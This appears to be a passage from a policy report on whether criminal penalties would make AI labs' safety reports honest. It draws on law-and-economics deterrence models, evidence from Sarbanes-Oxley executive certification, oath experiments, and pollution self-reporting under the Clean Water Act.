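The calculation is different for the officer who signs the report. Suppose the head of safety signs it and would gain $2 million in bonus and share value from the launch. With the same one-in-ten chance of punishment, the threat works if the officer regards the penalty as worse than losing $20 million. An officer who would give up $25 million to stay out of prison faces an expected loss of $2.5 million, which is more than the gain, so reporting honestly is the better choice. A founder whose shares would rise by $50 million is much harder to deter, because the sentence would have to seem worse than losing $500 million.

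Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state has reason to punish employees even though companies can discipline their own staff, because the state can impose larger penalties. In their numerical example, an accident causes $500,000 of harm, and an employee can cut its probability from 4 per cent to 1 per cent by taking care that costs the employee $2,000. The care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of harm on average. But if the employer can only withhold about $32,000 in wages after an accident, taking care saves the employee just $970 in expected losses. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, taking care saves the employee $4,000, so the employee does it. The firm must pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its costs per employee still fall from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

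In their model, they turn to prison when even the largest fine an employee could pay would produce too little care. Prison is worth using if its cost to society is low enough. They would punish only employees who fall below a set standard of care.

This employee's carelessness costs the company money, whereas a lie that saves a launch makes it money. Mullin and Snyder (2009), in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, study crimes that benefit the firm and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Courts sometimes convict the innocent, so law-abiding firms must pay employees extra to accept that risk, whereas a fine on the firm only moves money to the government. They therefore find that punishing the firm alone usually deters crime at the lowest social cost.

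That result depends on the government being able to set a high enough fine and the company being able to pay it. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) note that prison may be a second-best alternative when statutory limits keep fines too low. California's cap is such a limit. Raising the cap could work for a company the size of Alphabet, but a developer with revenue of $600 million could not pay the $2 billion fine in the example, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing it adds no further threat. Hamdani and Klement also warn that very harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct.

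Companies can weaken the deterrent effect of a fine on an individual by paying it, directly or through insurance. In a 2002 survey that Mullin and Snyder cite, 98 per cent of American firms with more than 500 shareholders had insurance for their directors and officers. State laws forbid such cover for wilful crimes, although the legal scholar Christopher Stone argued in 1980 that the exclusion often fails in practice. But an individual cannot pass a prison term on to an insurer or to shareholders.

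But the company can pay the officer in advance for taking the risk. The officer in the example expects to lose $2.5 million and gain $2 million by lying, so a further $1 million bonus would make the lie worthwhile again, and a company with $200 million at stake has reason to pay it. An explicit offer to pay for the lie would be evidence of a conspiracy, but a generous bonus for launching on time would need no explanation. The threat of prison is therefore most useful against officers who have little to gain personally and whose companies cannot quietly compensate them. If an officer's pay depends heavily on the launch, a legislature would have to address the company's incentives too.

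Individual liability can also raise the chance of convicting the company. In an extension of their model, Mullin and Snyder let prosecutors reduce an employee's penalty in return for evidence. Even a small penalty can be enough to induce the employee to cooperate, provided the employer is not allowed to promise to cover it. A researcher who ran the hidden test and risks prosecution for helping to conceal it would have a reason to hand over the results. If that evidence raised the chance of convicting the head of safety from 50 to 80 per cent, that officer's expected cost would rise from $2.5 million to $4 million.

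### The penalty for lying and the penalty for what the report admits

An honest report may admit something punishable. Suppose a lab has broken one of its own safety commitments, and the fine is $1 million whether the lab reports the breach or officials discover it. Reporting costs the lab $1 million for certain, while staying silent costs $100,000 on average if the chance of punishment is one in ten. The lab will stay silent unless the law adds a separate penalty for concealment, of at least $9 million in this case. If the legislature doubles the fine for the breach, it must also double the concealment penalty, to $18 million. Raising only the fine would lead to fewer truthful reports.

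Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, distinguished the certain fine for a reported violation from the uncertain fine for under-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell later worked out the best combination of the two. In their model, an offender confesses if the penalty for confessing is no more than the expected penalty for staying silent. The state should therefore set the maximum penalty for lying and charge those who confess an amount equal to the expected penalty for silence. Because offenders expect to pay the same either way, the option to confess does not make the original offence more attractive. The state also saves money because it need not examine those who confess and can concentrate on those who report nothing wrong. Arun Malik, working independently on random pollution, also found in 1993 that self-reporting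 can save monitoring costs.

Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening false reporters with prison lets the state achieve the same deterrence with fewer inspections. If inspections are accurate, every offender confesses and nobody goes to prison. This argument supports prison only for lying, because a prison term for the breach itself would make offenders less willing to confess.

In practice that cost includes much more than fines, because a lab that reports a dangerous capability may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to delay a launch. In the opening example, the cost is the $200 million launch. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would add to this cost, so the penalty for concealing a danger would also have to outweigh a possible suspension.

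Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences*, try to explain why many firms obey pollution standards even though the expected penalties are low. In their model, firms must report their own violations, and the regulator has the power to enforce compliance. Under plausible conditions, lowering the fine for violations increases compliance, because more violators report themselves and the regulator can then make them stop. The cheapest way to reach a given level of pollution is to set the fine for a self-reported violation at zero.

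A zero fine suits a violation that a regulator can correct, such as a faulty filter or a missing safety test. It is riskier for a breach that could do irreversible harm before anyone reports it, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model. The fine for such a breach also has to deter it, which is why Kaplow and Shavell keep the fine above zero.

A regulator can also reduce what a firm gains by lying. Caffera and Dubra (2006) designed a scheme in which firms in an industry report the cost of reducing pollution, and the regulator sets the strictest standard consistent with their reports. A firm that exaggerates its costs gains nothing if another firm tells the truth, so even a tiny fine with a tiny chance of detection makes honesty the best choice. The scheme would be hard to apply to AI safety tests, because a regulator can learn little about one lab's model from another lab's results.

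### Heavier penalties and fewer convictions

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that the chance of conviction, treated as fixed so far, depends on the penalty. Jurors who must be sure beyond reasonable doubt may demand stronger evidence when the penalty is harsher. Raising the penalty would then make conviction less likely, so setting the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime.

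*Criminal procedure*, a set of lecture notes from the Prague University of Economics and Business, shows how a heavier penalty can make jurors less willing to convict. If convicting an innocent person seems four times as bad to a juror as acquitting a guilty one, the juror should convict when at least 80 per cent sure of guilt. If a heavier penalty makes the wrongful conviction seem nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. The heavier penalty backfires when the actual conviction rate falls by a larger percentage than the conviction rate needed for deterrence.

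The head of safety's case shows how this could happen. Suppose the officer would give up $25 million to avoid prison, and prosecutors convict half of those whose lies they detect. A legislature then doubles the sentence. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that the first year in prison hurts more than a later one, so suppose the officer would give up $40 million to avoid the longer term. If the conviction rate stayed at 50 per cent, the expected cost of lying would rise from $2.5 million to $4 million. If it fell to 20 per cent, the expected cost would be only $1.6 million. That is less than the $2 million gain from lying, so the longer sentence would fail to deter the officer even though the shorter one had succeeded. The longer sentence deters this officer only if the conviction rate stays above 25 per cent.

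Some evidence supports Andreoni's premise about juries. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1772 and 1871. When Parliament abolished the death penalty for an offence, the chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The halt in transporting convicts to America during the Revolutionary War raised it by about 5 points, and both effects lasted. Threatening an executive with two years in prison changes the punishment much less than abolishing the death penalty did, so the 22-point rise is a poor guide to the size of the effect on modern juries.

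Prosecutors may avoid a harsh penalty by reducing the charges before a jury hears the case. The *Criminal procedure* notes describe David Bjerk's 2005 study of American "three strikes" laws, which impose life sentences on some repeat offenders. Prosecutors became about 8 per cent more likely to reduce the charges of defendants who faced such a sentence, while conviction rates at trial did not change significantly. A prosecutor who thinks prison too harsh for a misleading safety report could likewise settle for a civil fine.

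The Andreoni effect is a reason to choose moderate sentences, but the derivation in the notes does not show that actual sentences are already so severe that increasing them would backfire. The effect should also be weaker for fines than for prison, so a large fine on a company would lower the chance of conviction less than a long prison sentence would.

### Reputation, norms and honest disagreement

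The basic condition leaves out how customers, investors and colleagues react when they learn of a lie. Their reactions can hurt the lab without a conviction, so the chance of this harm depends only on d, the chance of detection. If exposure would cost the lab $1 billion in lost business, a one-in-five chance of detection makes the expected loss $200 million, enough to cancel the gain from the launch. But a lab concerned about its reputation also has more to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, so this concern can push it toward honest reporting or away from it.

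People also follow rules when they would gain by breaking them. Many scientists, for example, would refuse to falsify a test result however unlikely they were to be caught. In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, which they attributed to people's limited ability to calculate the best choice. A penalty just above the break-even point will therefore not make every officer honest, and a fine far below it may still have some effect.

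Honest disagreement is harder for the theory to handle. The simplest models assume that the reporter knows the truth and that an examination will reveal it, but experts can disagree about whether an AI test shows a dangerous capability. Kaplow and Shavell consider examiners who make mistakes. Suppose examiners wrongly clear 30 per cent of the guilty people they examine and wrongly condemn 20 per cent of the innocent. The expected punishments for the guilty and the innocent then differ by only half as much as they would with perfect examiners, so the state must double the penalty or the number of examinations to restore the difference. In the best scheme in their model, all the guilty confess, so everyone punished for false reporting is innocent.

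Requiring prosecutors to prove a knowing lie protects many of these people, but it also lets more liars escape punishment. Polinsky and Shavell note that employees who fear being wrongly found at fault may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. An AI lab could avoid the risk by not running a test whose result it might later have to defend.

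## Did criminal certification make company accounts more accurate?

American company accounts are the nearest thing to a large-scale test of criminal penalties for false self-reporting. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of almost every company that files public accounts in the United States have had to certify the accounts in writing. An officer who signs knowing that the accounts are false can go to prison. Accounts did become more cautious after the change, but Congress changed many other rules in the same months, and prosecutors have seldom charged anyone with the new crime.

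### The sworn statements of August 2002

The requirement followed a series of large accounting frauds. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) describes how the energy company Enron used complex partnerships to keep more than $500 million of debt off its books. WorldCom, a telephone company, inflated its profits by recording at least $3.8 billion of running costs as long-term investments. In such cases, a chief executive could say that subordinates had prepared the figures.

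On June 27, 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of the largest American companies, those with revenue above $1.2 billion, to make sworn statements about their companies' recent reports. The *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* listed 947 companies (SEC, 2002). Each officer had to either swear that the reports were materially accurate and complete or explain under oath why they could not. They also had to say whether they had reviewed the statement with the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

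An officer with something to hide therefore had to choose between confessing and telling a new lie under oath. Very few confessed. Reports from 691 of the companies were due on August 14, and the SEC (2002) concluded that the officers of 16 of those companies had not certified theirs. SEC chairman Harvey Pitt said the procedures "had the desired effect".

The count cannot distinguish companies with accurate accounts from companies whose officers swore falsely. Officers of HealthSouth, which ran rehabilitation hospitals, swore to its accounts that August. The following March, two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to crimes that included false certification, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2004). The oaths also did not prompt many corrections to old accounts.

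### Sections 302 and 906

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002, two weeks before the deadline for the sworn statements. The Act created two certifications, and officers sign both.

Section 302 covers quarterly and annual reports. The officer states that they have reviewed the report and, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. The officer also takes responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. The SEC (2002) said that by August 29 the duty would cover all companies that file periodic reports, including foreign ones. A false certification under section 302 is generally a civil matter for the SEC, although the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that prosecutors could pursue egregious cases as fraud.

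Section 906 is the criminal clause. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires the two officers to certify that a report "fully complies" with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances "in all material respects". The clause has two levels of penalty:

| State of mind | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies "knowing" that the report does not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
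| "Willfully" certifies, with the same knowledge | $5 million | 20 years |

The difference between the two levels is unclear. In some Supreme Court decisions, a person acts "knowingly" by knowing the facts and "willfully" by also knowing that the conduct is unlawful. But section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report that breaks legal requirements, so an officer who knows that the report breaks them arguably also knows that certifying it is unlawful. In *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*, Walpin predicted that the same evidence would usually prove both levels, and that prosecutors would then offer the ten-year maximum in return for a guilty plea or cooperation.

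Either way, an honest mistake is not a crime. Nor is ordinary carelessness, which distinguishes section 906 from Britain's named-manager offence.

The clause also changed the law less than its penalties suggest. Before 2002, as the Washington Legal Foundation notes, anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false periodic report already faced up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Sarbanes-Oxley raised those penalties too. The clause's main addition was the signature, which makes it harder for a chief executive to claim that the accounts were someone else's responsibility. A law requiring AI executives to certify reports to a federal office would likewise mainly add a signature, because section 1001 already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government.

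### Prosecutions under section 906

The Justice Department's Corporate Fraud Task Force, which President Bush set up in July 2002, obtained 1,236 convictions in its first five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief financial officers. But Plourd (2007) reported that only three of the finance chiefs were convicted of directly violating Sarbanes-Oxley. The total left out some prominent cases, such as those of the Enron and WorldCom finance chiefs, which another team handled. The Act also created a separate crime of securities fraud, with a maximum sentence of 25 years, which played a role in more than 50 cases.

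In the best-known prosecution, an Alabama jury acquitted HealthSouth's founder, Richard Scrushy, on all 36 counts in June 2005 after 21 days of deliberation, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* recounts. Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act, and observers had considered the case among the strongest of the period. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty.

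The verdict is weak evidence about section 906 in particular. The certification charge was one of 36 counts and "was not the linchpin of the government case", according to legal analysts cited by the Los Angeles Times (2005). Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought that jurors who believed Scrushy knew of the fraud would have convicted him of false certification too. They also blamed the acquittal on the complexity of the case, which had a 37-page verdict form.

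The case does show that a signature proves an officer vouched for the accounts, but not that the officer knew they were false. The Alabama jury acquitted Scrushy even after hearing from former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty. In 2009 an Alabama judge held him responsible for the fraud in a shareholders' lawsuit and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The judge heard that case without a jury and under the lower civil standard of proof.

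Other prosecutions have succeeded, usually with certification as an extra charge:

- Brian Block, finance chief of a large property company, overstated a measure of its 2014 performance by about $13 million. A jury convicted him on six counts, two of them for false certifications, and he received 18 months in prison (as told in *Former American Realty Capital Partners CFO Sentenced for Accounting Fraud* (2017)).
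- Cary Lee Peterson, chief executive of a tiny company called RVPlus, reported a nonexistent $1.8 billion contract with a Nigerian state ministry, among other inventions. He received 52 months for two counts of false certification and one of securities fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Microcap Company CEO Sentenced to 52 Months in Prison for Securities Fraud*.
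- A chief executive named Wilson received ten years for offences that included securities fraud, lying to an accountant, lying to investigators and wrongful certification. An appeals court upheld the convictions in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2018).

Prosecutors could have charged all three men without section 906. These cases suggest that the section is rarely used because prosecutors who can prove that an officer knew about a fraud can usually charge the fraud itself. It might instead be rarely used because it deters most false certifications, but that explanation is less simple.

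The SEC has made little more use of the civil certification, even though civil cases are easier to prove. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) studied more than two decades of SEC enforcement and found almost no certification cases against the heads of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American firms. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), they count fewer than two dozen certification actions against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. By comparison, the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. They read Section 302 as covering negligent certifications as well as deliberate ones, yet the SEC has never brought a case for negligent certification alone and has apparently brought only one for knowing false certification alone.

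A twenty-year maximum sentence may deter little when convictions are this rare, and the chance of prosecution also changes with the government's priorities. Wiggins and Palma (2026) reported in *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* that the United States had fewer white-collar prosecutions in 2025 than in any year since at least 1986. A legislature that makes false AI safety reports a crime cannot ensure that later prosecutors will enforce the law.

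### How investors reacted

If investors believe an oath makes accounts more reliable, they should pay more for the shares of companies whose officers take it. Several researchers tested this by comparing share prices around the 2002 filings with the prices expected from ordinary market movements.

Studies disagree about the effect of certification. Chang, Chen, Liao and Mishra (2006) found that certifying companies gained value. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell their shares also narrowed, a sign that traders worried less about hidden information. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no such benefit. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said, as Yeager reported in *FSU researcher*.

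Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, sided with the first group after studying 833 companies. Officers of 816 signed in exactly the form the SEC required, and those companies' shares rose significantly more than expected on the filing day. The five companies that explained why they could not certify had no statistically significant gain, but only because there were so few of them. Their average score was slightly higher than that of the 816, at 151 against 127. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that investors favored companies that certified over those that explained why they could not.

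The scores look wrong, because their standard deviation should have been about 1 if certification had no effect, but the paper reports 572 for the full sample. Most companies also filed within the same two weeks, so a common shock to large companies could have moved many of their shares together, but the statistical test treats the share movements as independent.

Paul Griffin and David Lont measured how far prices moved in either direction. In a letter to the SEC enclosing their study, Griffin (2003) reported unusually large movements around the order, the passage of the Act and the first certifications. Griffin and Lont compared these with movements at the same companies in earlier years and controlled for earnings announcements. They also criticized a 2002 draft by Bhattacharya and colleagues for comparing companies that had certified by August 14 with companies that had not, because most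 of those that had not were simply going to file later.

However, larger price movements are not a sign of more accurate accounts. Griffin attributed them to investors' uncertainty about what the new rules would cost, and warned that companies might have to pay more to raise money if that uncertainty lasted. The studies of share prices at best measure what investors believed, so they cannot show whether the accounts improved.

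### Accruals before and after the Act

Accounting researchers can rarely observe a lie, so they look for signs that managers have pushed profits up or down. They most often look at accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it receives from its operations. Suppose a company sells $10 million of goods in December, with payment due in January. It records the sales at once and must estimate how much of the money it will never collect. If the manager assumes 2 per cent instead of 5 per cent, December's profit is $300,000 higher, although the company has received no more cash.

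Many accruals are ordinary, so researchers use changes in sales and the value of a company's equipment to predict its ordinary accruals. They call the difference between actual and predicted accruals "discretionary accruals" and treat a large difference as a sign of manipulation. The measure is rough, because honest accounts also show a large difference in an unusual year.

Accounts improved as measured by discretionary accruals, which Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found were lower after the Act than before it. They also found that companies recorded losses faster than gains. Accountants call this conservatism, and it is different from accuracy. A manager who fears prison for overstating profits has a reason to understate them, and a reader may then underestimate the company. Similarly, a lab might overstate a model's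 danger in a safety report to protect its executives. Regulators might prefer this to understating the danger, but it would still make reports less informative.

Wang, Sheu and Chung (2011), in *Corporate governance reform and earnings management*, compared 1,149 non-financial companies in 1999–2001 with the same companies in 2002–2004. They estimated each company's normal accruals from its previous nine years, then measured how far its actual accruals departed from that estimate in either direction. The departures became significantly smaller after the Act at both small and large companies. Companies with high underlying earnings also became less likely to push their reported profits down, which managers sometimes do to avoid raising expectations for the next year.

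But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the Act restrained companies with poor underlying results, which had the most reason to exaggerate, from inflating their reported profits. That result fits the prediction that a penalty is least likely to deter the labs with the riskiest models. The sample may also make the Act look more effective than it was, because it left out companies that closed during the period, some of which may have manipulated their accounts heavily before they failed.

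Other studies reached different conclusions about which companies improved. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, a University of Hawaii dissertation, found that the Act reduced upward manipulation of earnings more than downward, and had its largest effect at companies with high discretionary accruals. In a separate analysis of the SEC's order, the apparent effects held under one alternative way of estimating accruals but not another. Companies that certified late showed no consistent sign of having inflated their profits.

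Quarterly accounts show a similar split. After sections 302 and 906 took effect, abnormal accruals fell at the companies that had managed their earnings most aggressively but rose at those that had done so least. The threat of prison may have restrained the worst offenders, but the same pattern would appear without a change in the law, because companies with unusually high or low accruals in one period tend to have more normal ones in the next.

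Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, used a different sign of manipulation. If managers adjust profits to satisfy analysts, suspiciously many companies will match the analysts' forecast or beat it by a tiny amount. After the two sections took effect, companies became less likely to do this in the second, third and fourth quarters. This agrees with the evidence from accruals, although managers can also reach a forecast without manipulating the accounts.

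### From adjusting the books to adjusting the business

A company that needs another $5 million of profit this quarter can postpone research, cancel advertising or offer discounts to bring forward next quarter's sales. It can also produce more goods than it needs, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each unit sold. The accounts will record real transactions correctly but mislead a reader who takes the profit as a sign of how well the business is doing. These choices may also leave the company worse off.

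Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that American managers moved towards manipulating earnings through business decisions after 2002. Manipulation through accruals had risen steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions had been falling before the Act and then rose. After the Act, companies that only just reached an important earnings target relied less on accruals and more on business decisions than similar companies had before.

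The two trends reversed at about the same time and in opposite directions, which makes substitution a plausible explanation. A survey of about 400 financial executives, published by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in 2005, supports this explanation. Around 80 per cent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. Auditors have no basis for objecting to a smaller advertising budget, although they can challenge an accounting estimate.

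If criminal liability contributed to the shift, it made the books more accurate but also gave managers a reason to distort the underlying business activity. AI labs could similarly run weak safety tests and truthfully certify the results.

### Separating the criminal clause from everything else

All these studies compare accounts from before the Act with accounts from after it. The effect of one clause is unusually hard to isolate this way because other events around 2002 could also have made managers more careful. The frauds at Enron and WorldCom had alarmed investors and directors. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed. Congress created a new regulator for auditors, required audits of internal controls under section 404 and protected employees who reported fraud. The government's new task force was prosecuting executives.

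Even the criminal changes came at the same time, so a manager who inflated profits in 2003 faced all of them. The Justice Department's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* lists section 906 alongside changes to the penalties for mail and wire fraud, a new offence covering attempts and conspiracies, and amendments to the sentencing guidelines for white-collar crime.

Manipulation through accruals peaked around the passage of the Act, according to Cohen and colleagues, and a peak tends to be followed by a decline. If a study measures change from that peak, its estimate of the Act's effect will include some improvement that might have happened anyway.

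To measure the effect of the criminal clause, researchers would need two similar groups of companies whose officers signed the same certificates, but where only one group's officers could go to prison for lying. The SEC's 2002 order came closest to this, because it covered companies just above $1.2 billion in revenue and left out those just below. But section 302 extended certification to all reporting companies by August 29, about two months after the order, and section 906 had already taken effect. Few companies would have published another set of accounts in that time. The comparison would also measure the effect of swearing an oath rather than the threat of prison, since officers of the smaller companies could already go to prison for knowingly filing false reports.

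*The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) studied 410 companies that had to correct published accounts between 1997 and 2006. It used a different cut-off in the Act, the temporary exemption from section 404 for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. After the Act, exempt companies became 45 per cent more likely to replace their chief executive after a correction, while fully covered companies became 26 per cent less likely to. There was no such difference for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts.

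Pozner and colleagues think meeting the stricter rules made a company look trustworthy, so its board felt less pressure to dismiss anyone. Executives in both groups had to certify their accounts, so the result does not measure the effect of certification. Section 404 also did not bind larger companies until late 2004, more than two years into the study's post-Act period. Still, the finding raises the possibility that formal compliance can protect the people it is supposed to hold responsible. If an AI company's board treated a signed safety certificate as proof that its officers had behaved properly, the certificate could make the board less likely to discipline them.

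The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which Lacey and colleagues compare with Sarbanes-Oxley, provides evidence over a longer period, but that evidence is even weaker. The Act required companies to keep accurate records after investigators found that several had disguised bribes in their books. Lockheed, an aircraft maker whose bribes helped bring about the Act, was involved in further bribery cases over the next two decades. But one company's conduct cannot establish that the law failed to deter others. The Act also placed the duty on companies, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley made the chief executive personally accountable.

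### China's longer prison terms

An amendment in China raised the maximum prison term for disclosing false information to investors from three years to ten, effective March 1, 2021, according to Caixin Global's *China Approves Heavier Penalties on Capital Market Violations* (2020). It also removed the 200,000 yuan limit on the fine (then about $30,600). The maximum term for fraud in issuing securities rose from five years to fifteen. Lawyers and accountants who commit fraud in share issues or major transactions can receive up to ten years.

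Because false disclosure was already a crime, the Chinese change could in principle show what a longer sentence adds, which the American reforms cannot. But comparing accounts before and after March 2021 would not isolate the effect of the longer sentence, because a revised securities law had come into force exactly one year earlier. That law raised the maximum administrative fine on a company for false disclosure from 600,000 yuan to 10 million, and made it easier for investors to sue as a group. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou used the new procedure to order Kangmei Pharmaceutical and others to pay investors about 2.5 billion yuan. If companies became more careful that winter, fear of lawsuits may have been the reason.

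The longer prison sentence also applied to listed companies nationwide at the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. A convincing study would have to identify companies whose executives had more reason than others to fear prison, and show that these companies' accounts had moved in parallel with other companies' accounts before the change.

### Signatures and oaths

Signing a certificate might also make people more honest without any threat of punishment, by reminding them that honesty is expected. If so, a legislature could get much of the benefit by requiring a signature without adding criminal penalties.

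For some years the best-known evidence was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman. It reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In its field experiment, customers of an American car insurer reported how far they had driven, knowing that a higher figure could raise their premium. Those who signed first supposedly reported about 10 per cent more miles.

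In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments, none of which found that signing first reduced dishonesty. One of the six, with 1,235 participants, repeated a laboratory experiment from the original paper. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in the insurance experiment, and the journal retracted the original paper.

The retraction matters less for certification than it may seem to, because everyone in the insurance experiment signed. The experiment compared two places for the signature, so it could not have tested whether signing is better than not signing.

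Experiments on oaths come closer to that question, and their results are more encouraging. Jacquemet, Luchini, Rosaz and Shogren (2019) asked some participants to sign an oath to tell the truth before a game in which lying could earn them money. The oath cut lying by half when the instructions called a false message a lie, but had a weaker effect when they used neutral language. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game about paying tax. Of the 21 oaths tested, ten significantly increased honest payment, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect.

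The wording of a certificate may therefore matter. Section 906 has executives certify that a report "fully complies" with two provisions of a securities statute, which is very different from promising not to lie. An AI law could use plainer language in its certificate.

The experiments are still a weak guide to how an executive would behave. Participants played for small sums and decided whether to lie within minutes of taking the oath. A chief executive signs a similar certificate four times a year, usually on lawyers' advice, and may stand to gain or lose millions of dollars depending on the certified figures.

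## Did criminal penalties make pollution reports more accurate?

Pollution researchers can sometimes check reports against satellites and independent monitors that measure the same air, whereas accounting researchers usually have to infer dishonesty from odd patterns in profits. American plants have reported their own discharges under threat of prison for false reporting since the 1970s, and China introduced a similar threat in 2017.

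### How an American plant reports its discharges

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to release pollutants into a river, lake or coastal water. The permit sets limits and specifies what the plant must sample and how often. The U.S. Code's *Records and reports; inspections* is the legal basis for the monitoring, records and reports. The plant tests its own samples or pays a laboratory to test them, then submits a discharge monitoring report with the results to the regulator, usually a state agency. If the permit allows 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre and the plant measures 38, it must report 38 and so provide evidence of its own violation.

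Under the federal rule *Signatories to permit applications and reports* (eCFR), a company's permit application must be signed by a senior officer, such as a vice-president in charge of a main business function, or by a plant manager with enough authority over the site. That person can delegate the signing of routine reports, in writing, to someone with overall responsibility for the plant or for environmental matters, such as a superintendent.

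The signer certifies that qualified staff gathered the information under a system designed for the purpose. They also certify that they asked the people responsible and that, based on the answers, the report is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The certificate ends with a warning about "the possibility of fine and imprisonment for knowing violations".

Unlike the section 906 certificate for company accounts, the certificate on a pollution report includes a statement about what the signer did. A superintendent who signs without asking anyone has falsely claimed to have made inquiries, even if they know nothing about the figures. An AI law could likewise require the head of safety to certify that they had questioned the people who ran the tests.

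### The crimes of false reporting and tampering

The Clean Water Act makes two kinds of dishonest reporting a crime, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution*. The first is knowingly making a material false statement in a document the Act requires. The second is knowingly falsifying, tampering with or "rendering inaccurate" a required monitoring device or method. Each carries up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A repeat offence carries up to four years and a fine of $20,000 a day.

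The Clean Air Act also sets a two-year maximum sentence for a first offence, but it criminalizes more conduct. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Clean Air Act* lists knowingly omitting material information from a required document, failing to file one and failing to install a required monitor. The same wording in an AI law would make it a crime for a lab to knowingly leave its worst test result out of a required report.

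A manager who honestly reports exceeding a limit is unlikely to go to prison, because regulators deal with the vast majority of violations through civil remedies. A knowing illegal discharge carries up to three years in prison and $50,000 a day. That is more than the pollution statute's own penalty for lying about it, whereas Kaplow and Shavell would punish the lie more heavily. But prosecutors can also charge the lie under section 1001, which has a five-year maximum.

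### How often prosecutors use these crimes

Ozymy and Jarrell (2021) examined 828 Clean Water Act prosecutions that resulted from EPA criminal investigations between 1983 and 2019. They classed 680 as mainly about illegal discharges, 99 as mainly about false reporting and eight as mainly about tampering. Prosecutors therefore brought fewer than three false-reporting cases a year, while tens of thousands of facilities hold discharge permits. The count of 99 is somewhat low because lying often accompanied another crime, and prosecutors charged at least one defendant with making false statements in 135 cases.

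Individuals were the principal defendants in 70 of the 99 false-reporting cases. The examples Ozymy and Jarrell describe mostly involve people who ran treatment plants or laboratories rather than senior executives of large companies. Mari Leigh Childs, a wastewater operator in Mississippi, invented at least eight quarters of laboratory data for two treatment plants and received six months of home confinement and five years of probation. The manager of a public treatment plant in Louisiana told five employees to submit fraudulent water samples and received five years of probation and a $10,000 fine.

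In *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime*, Uhlmann (2014) studied the 864 defendants whom federal prosecutors charged with pollution crimes between 2005 and 2010. About 39 per cent had deceived regulators in required reports or records. But of the 307 defendants charged under the Clean Water Act, only 22 faced its false-statement charge and 14 its tampering charge. Prosecutors more often used the general criminal code, under which they charged 170 of the 864 with false statements. Uhlmann suggests that they may prefer it because judges know it better and its maximum sentence is longer. As with section 906, the Clean Water Act's false-statement crime seems to have added little to what prosecutors could already charge.

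These figures cover only people investigators caught, so they cannot show how common lying is. According to Ozymy and Jarrell, investigators typically learn of environmental crimes from companies' own documents, civil inspectors and former employees, so a plant with consistent paperwork and loyal staff could go undetected for years.

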